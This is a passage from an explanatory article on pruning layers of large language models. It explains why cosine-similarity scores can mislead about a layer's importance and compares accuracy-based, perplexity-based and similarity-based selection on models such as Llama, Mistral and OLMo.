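*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) proves that the similarity score can't guarantee that a layer is safe to delete. For any set of distinct labelled texts and any small positive number ε, there is a decoder-only transformer that labels every text correctly, but labels every text wrongly once the layer with the lowest score, ε, is deleted.

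The simplest version of their proof uses three layers and hidden states of three numbers. The model answers "class 0" if the first number is larger than the second, and "class 1" if the second is larger. Every text belongs to class 0. With concrete values filled in, the layers do the following:

| | Hidden state | Score of the layer | Hidden state if layer 2 is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 1, 0) | | (0, 1, 0) |
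| Layer 1 adds 100 to the third number | (0, 1, 100) | 0.99 | (0, 1, 100) |
| Layer 2 adds 1 to the first number | (1, 1, 100) | 0.00005 | |
| Layer 3 adds 100 times the first number to itself and takes 100 from the third | (101, 1, 0) | 0.99 | (0, 1, 0) |

The model correctly predicts class 0 with all three layers, but predicts class 1 without layer 2, because layer 3 then has nothing to multiply. Replacing 100 with a large enough number brings layer 2's score arbitrarily close to 0.

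For this to happen, a later layer has to amplify the small change, which Hinostroza and colleagues call a snowball effect. Other layers also have to make large changes in dimensions that don't affect the answer, as layers 1 and 3 do with the third number. Those changes give layers 1 and 3 high scores, so a method that deletes the lowest-scoring layer deletes layer 2.

The theorem shows only that such a transformer exists. The one in the proof is built by hand, has its attention switched off and memorises the texts, so it isn't evidence of how often trained models behave this way. But something like the second condition is common in real models. In models with outlier dimensions, a layer that doesn't change the huge values gets a score close to 0 almost regardless of what it does to the other coordinates. The first condition is also plausible, because even without amplification, a probe can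 easily read a feature that barely changes the cosine.

### How badly the score does in practice

Hinostroza and colleagues then deleted layers from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo one at a time and measured the loss of accuracy on ten datasets, including common-sense questions, science questions, code and maths. They left out the first two and last two layers, which are obviously important, leaving 28 layers per model. The correlation between a layer's similarity score and the change in accuracy after its removal was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. A score that predicted the change perfectly would have a correlation near −1. The squared correlations show that the similarity score accounted for about 21%, 5% and 2% of the variation in the change in accuracy.

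They also ranked the layers of each model by both methods. The similarity score substantially misranked 53.6% of the layers. It put a layer at the wrong exact rank in 93.8% of cases, but this figure is less informative because getting the exact rank out of 28 is a very strict test. A random order would be wrong 96.4% of the time, and even a good score would often be off by a place or two.

Some of this disagreement could be noise in the accuracies. If deleting either of two layers lowers accuracy by about one percentage point, their ranking depends on a handful of test questions. But noise can't explain the result for layer 16 of OLMo. That layer has a very low similarity score, yet deleting it lowered accuracy by 66% on average across the ten datasets, and to chance on the harder set of science questions. Hinostroza and colleagues interpret this as a snowball effect in a trained model, where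 later layers amplify the change. They didn't trace which layers do this, so the mechanism is still a guess.

*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) used perplexity instead of accuracy to compare methods of choosing which layers to delete. In Qwen3-8B, selecting by similarity score gave the best single layer to delete, which raised perplexity by only 2.5%. Deleting five layers selected this way raised perplexity by 260%, or 138% in a rerun, compared with 45% for the best method. In Llama-3.1-8B, deleting three layers selected by the score raised perplexity by 490%, compared with 40% for three random layers.

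Garcia chose layers 2, 3 and 5 using one version of the score, whereas Gromov and colleagues found that the deeper layers are usually the ones that resemble their neighbours. Computing the score differently might have identified layers whose removal did less damage, so the Llama result needs some caution.

### Why relevance depends on the task

An earlier study by He and colleagues had drawn heatmaps of the similarity score for many datasets. The heatmaps looked much the same, and the study concluded that some layers are unimportant whatever the task. Hinostroza and colleagues redrew them using the loss of accuracy:

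relevance = 1 − (accuracy without the layer − chance) / (accuracy with it − chance)

The formula counts any accuracy below chance as equal to chance. For example, suppose a model scores 65% on four-option questions, where guessing scores 25%, and it scores 45% without a certain layer. The layer's relevance is 1 − (45 − 25)/(65 − 25), or 0.5. A negative relevance means that the model does better without the layer.

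In the new heatmaps, the effect of deleting a layer varied a lot between datasets. Deleting layer 14 of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41% on MathInstruct, a set of maths problems with solutions, but by only about 1% on CodeAlpaca, a set of programming tasks. Deleting layer 23 of Mistral raised accuracy by about 25% on MathInstruct and lowered it by about 6% on CodeAlpaca. Accuracy on these two datasets means predicting the last token of each example correctly, so it doesn't measure whether the model could still solve the problems.

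The two kinds of heatmap differ because the similarity score is calculated without using the answer. It measures how far a layer turns the vectors, which depends mostly on the size of the layer's update relative to the residual stream, and this relative size seems to be similar for most texts. Accuracy depends on whether answering the question requires what the layer adds. For example, a layer might turn every vector by five degrees on both maths and code, but add information that only the maths problems require.

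Hinostroza and colleagues report that relevance varied significantly more between datasets when they measured it by accuracy. Their test doesn't separate real differences between tasks from sampling noise, which also makes accuracies vary. But the heatmaps stabilized after about 500 examples. With that many examples, the sampling error in an accuracy is about two percentage points, far too small to produce a gap like the one for OLMo's layer 14. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) cites a related finding by Kim and colleagues that changing the objective used to judge the layers of Llama and Qwen can substantially change which ones look redundant.

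The score used to choose which layers to delete also affects whether reasoning appears to need all of them. Hinostroza and colleagues repeated the pruning experiment of Gromov and colleagues on Llama-3-8B, but deleted the layers that mattered least for accuracy on each task's training set. Performance on HellaSwag stayed above 75% after they removed 22% of the layers, and deleting two layers only slightly reduced performance on the maths word problems. Part of the improvement came from rescoring the remaining layers after each deletion instead of removing one continuous block, since performance on HellaSwag also fell less abruptly when they did this with the similarity score.

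### What the similarity score is still good for

The similarity score takes very little compute. One pass of the sample texts through the model is enough to score every layer, while measuring accuracy needs a separate run with each layer removed. Pruning a quarter of Llama-3-8B took about 9 minutes with the similarity score and 4.6 hours with accuracy.

It also works fairly well when no task is specified. Hinostroza and colleagues removed 25% of Llama-3-8B by several methods and averaged the accuracy over eight benchmarks. They did this both with a separate pruned model for each benchmark and with a single pruned model for all eight.

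| How they chose what to remove | One model per benchmark | One model for all |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Accuracy on the benchmarks' training data | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy on ARC-Easy, one of the eight | – | 63.2% |
| Accuracy on C4, ordinary web text | – | 50.2% |
| Similarity score | 59.5% | 60.1% |
| Change in the output probabilities | 57.4% | 55.4% |
| Perplexity | 54.9% | 47.1% |

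With one model for all benchmarks, choosing which layers to remove by accuracy beat choosing them by similarity score by five points, but only when the researchers could use training data from the same eight benchmarks. With web text alone, choosing by accuracy did ten points worse than choosing by similarity, which stayed at about 60% whatever texts they used. So the similarity score's insensitivity to the task, which makes it a misleading guide to what a layer does, is an advantage when the model's use isn't known in advance.

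The method of choosing which layers to remove matters less if the model is then fine-tuned. When Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers and fine-tuned the models, removing layers chosen by accuracy gave a score of 60.5% and removing layers chosen by similarity gave 59.6%, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Random deletion was also competitive. When they removed half the layers, the differences were larger: 42.2% for accuracy, 31.2% for similarity and 20.5% for random deletion.

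Newer pruning methods still use similarity, but in more elaborate ways. Ding and colleagues merge neighbouring layers instead of deleting them, and check each merge by comparing the model's final hidden states before and after it. This check would catch a small change that later layers amplify. Cutting LLaMA3-8B by 20% this way lowered its average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 70.2% to 67.0%.

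Usama and Jung group layers by their similarity to all the others and keep only the layer in each group that changes its input the most. With half their layers removed and after further training, 12 of 13 models had lower perplexity under this method than when Usama and Jung simply deleted the layers with the lowest scores. But the layers within a group were not interchangeable. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, keeping the layer most similar to the rest of its group gave a perplexity of 450, compared with 35 for keeping the layer that changes its input the most.

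### What deleting a layer can't show

Deleting a layer tests its importance more directly than measuring similarity does, but the results are not easy to interpret either. The next layer then receives a kind of vector it never received in training. Any drop in performance may come from this mismatch rather than from losing what the deleted layer added.

For example, suppose that a layer only doubles the length of every vector. Its similarity score is 0, and it adds no information about the text that a probe could find. In decoders that normalise each step's input, the next layer computes the same update whether or not the doubling layer is there. Without the doubling layer, that update is added to a vector half as long and turns it about twice as far, which changes the model's predictions.

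Fine-tuning after deleting a layer can repair a mismatch between the remaining layers, so a quick recovery suggests that the model needed little from the deleted layer. This isn't proof, because the remaining layers may have learned to perform the deleted layer's function.

A deletion that does no harm is just as ambiguous, because another layer may be able to do the same job. Suppose that in the family story, layers 10 and 12 can both retrieve the fact that Elizabeth is a daughter from the earlier text. The model would then still answer correctly if one of them were deleted, but not if both were. Someone who deleted only one layer at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though a probe could read the fact right after layer 10.

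Layers do seem to depend on each other in this way. In Mistral, layer 17 was only moderately important for MathInstruct at first, but became highly important after Hinostroza and colleagues deleted some later layers. Accuracy was 22% when they removed the eight layers that had looked least important at the start, and 44% when they measured importance again after each deletion and so removed a different eight.
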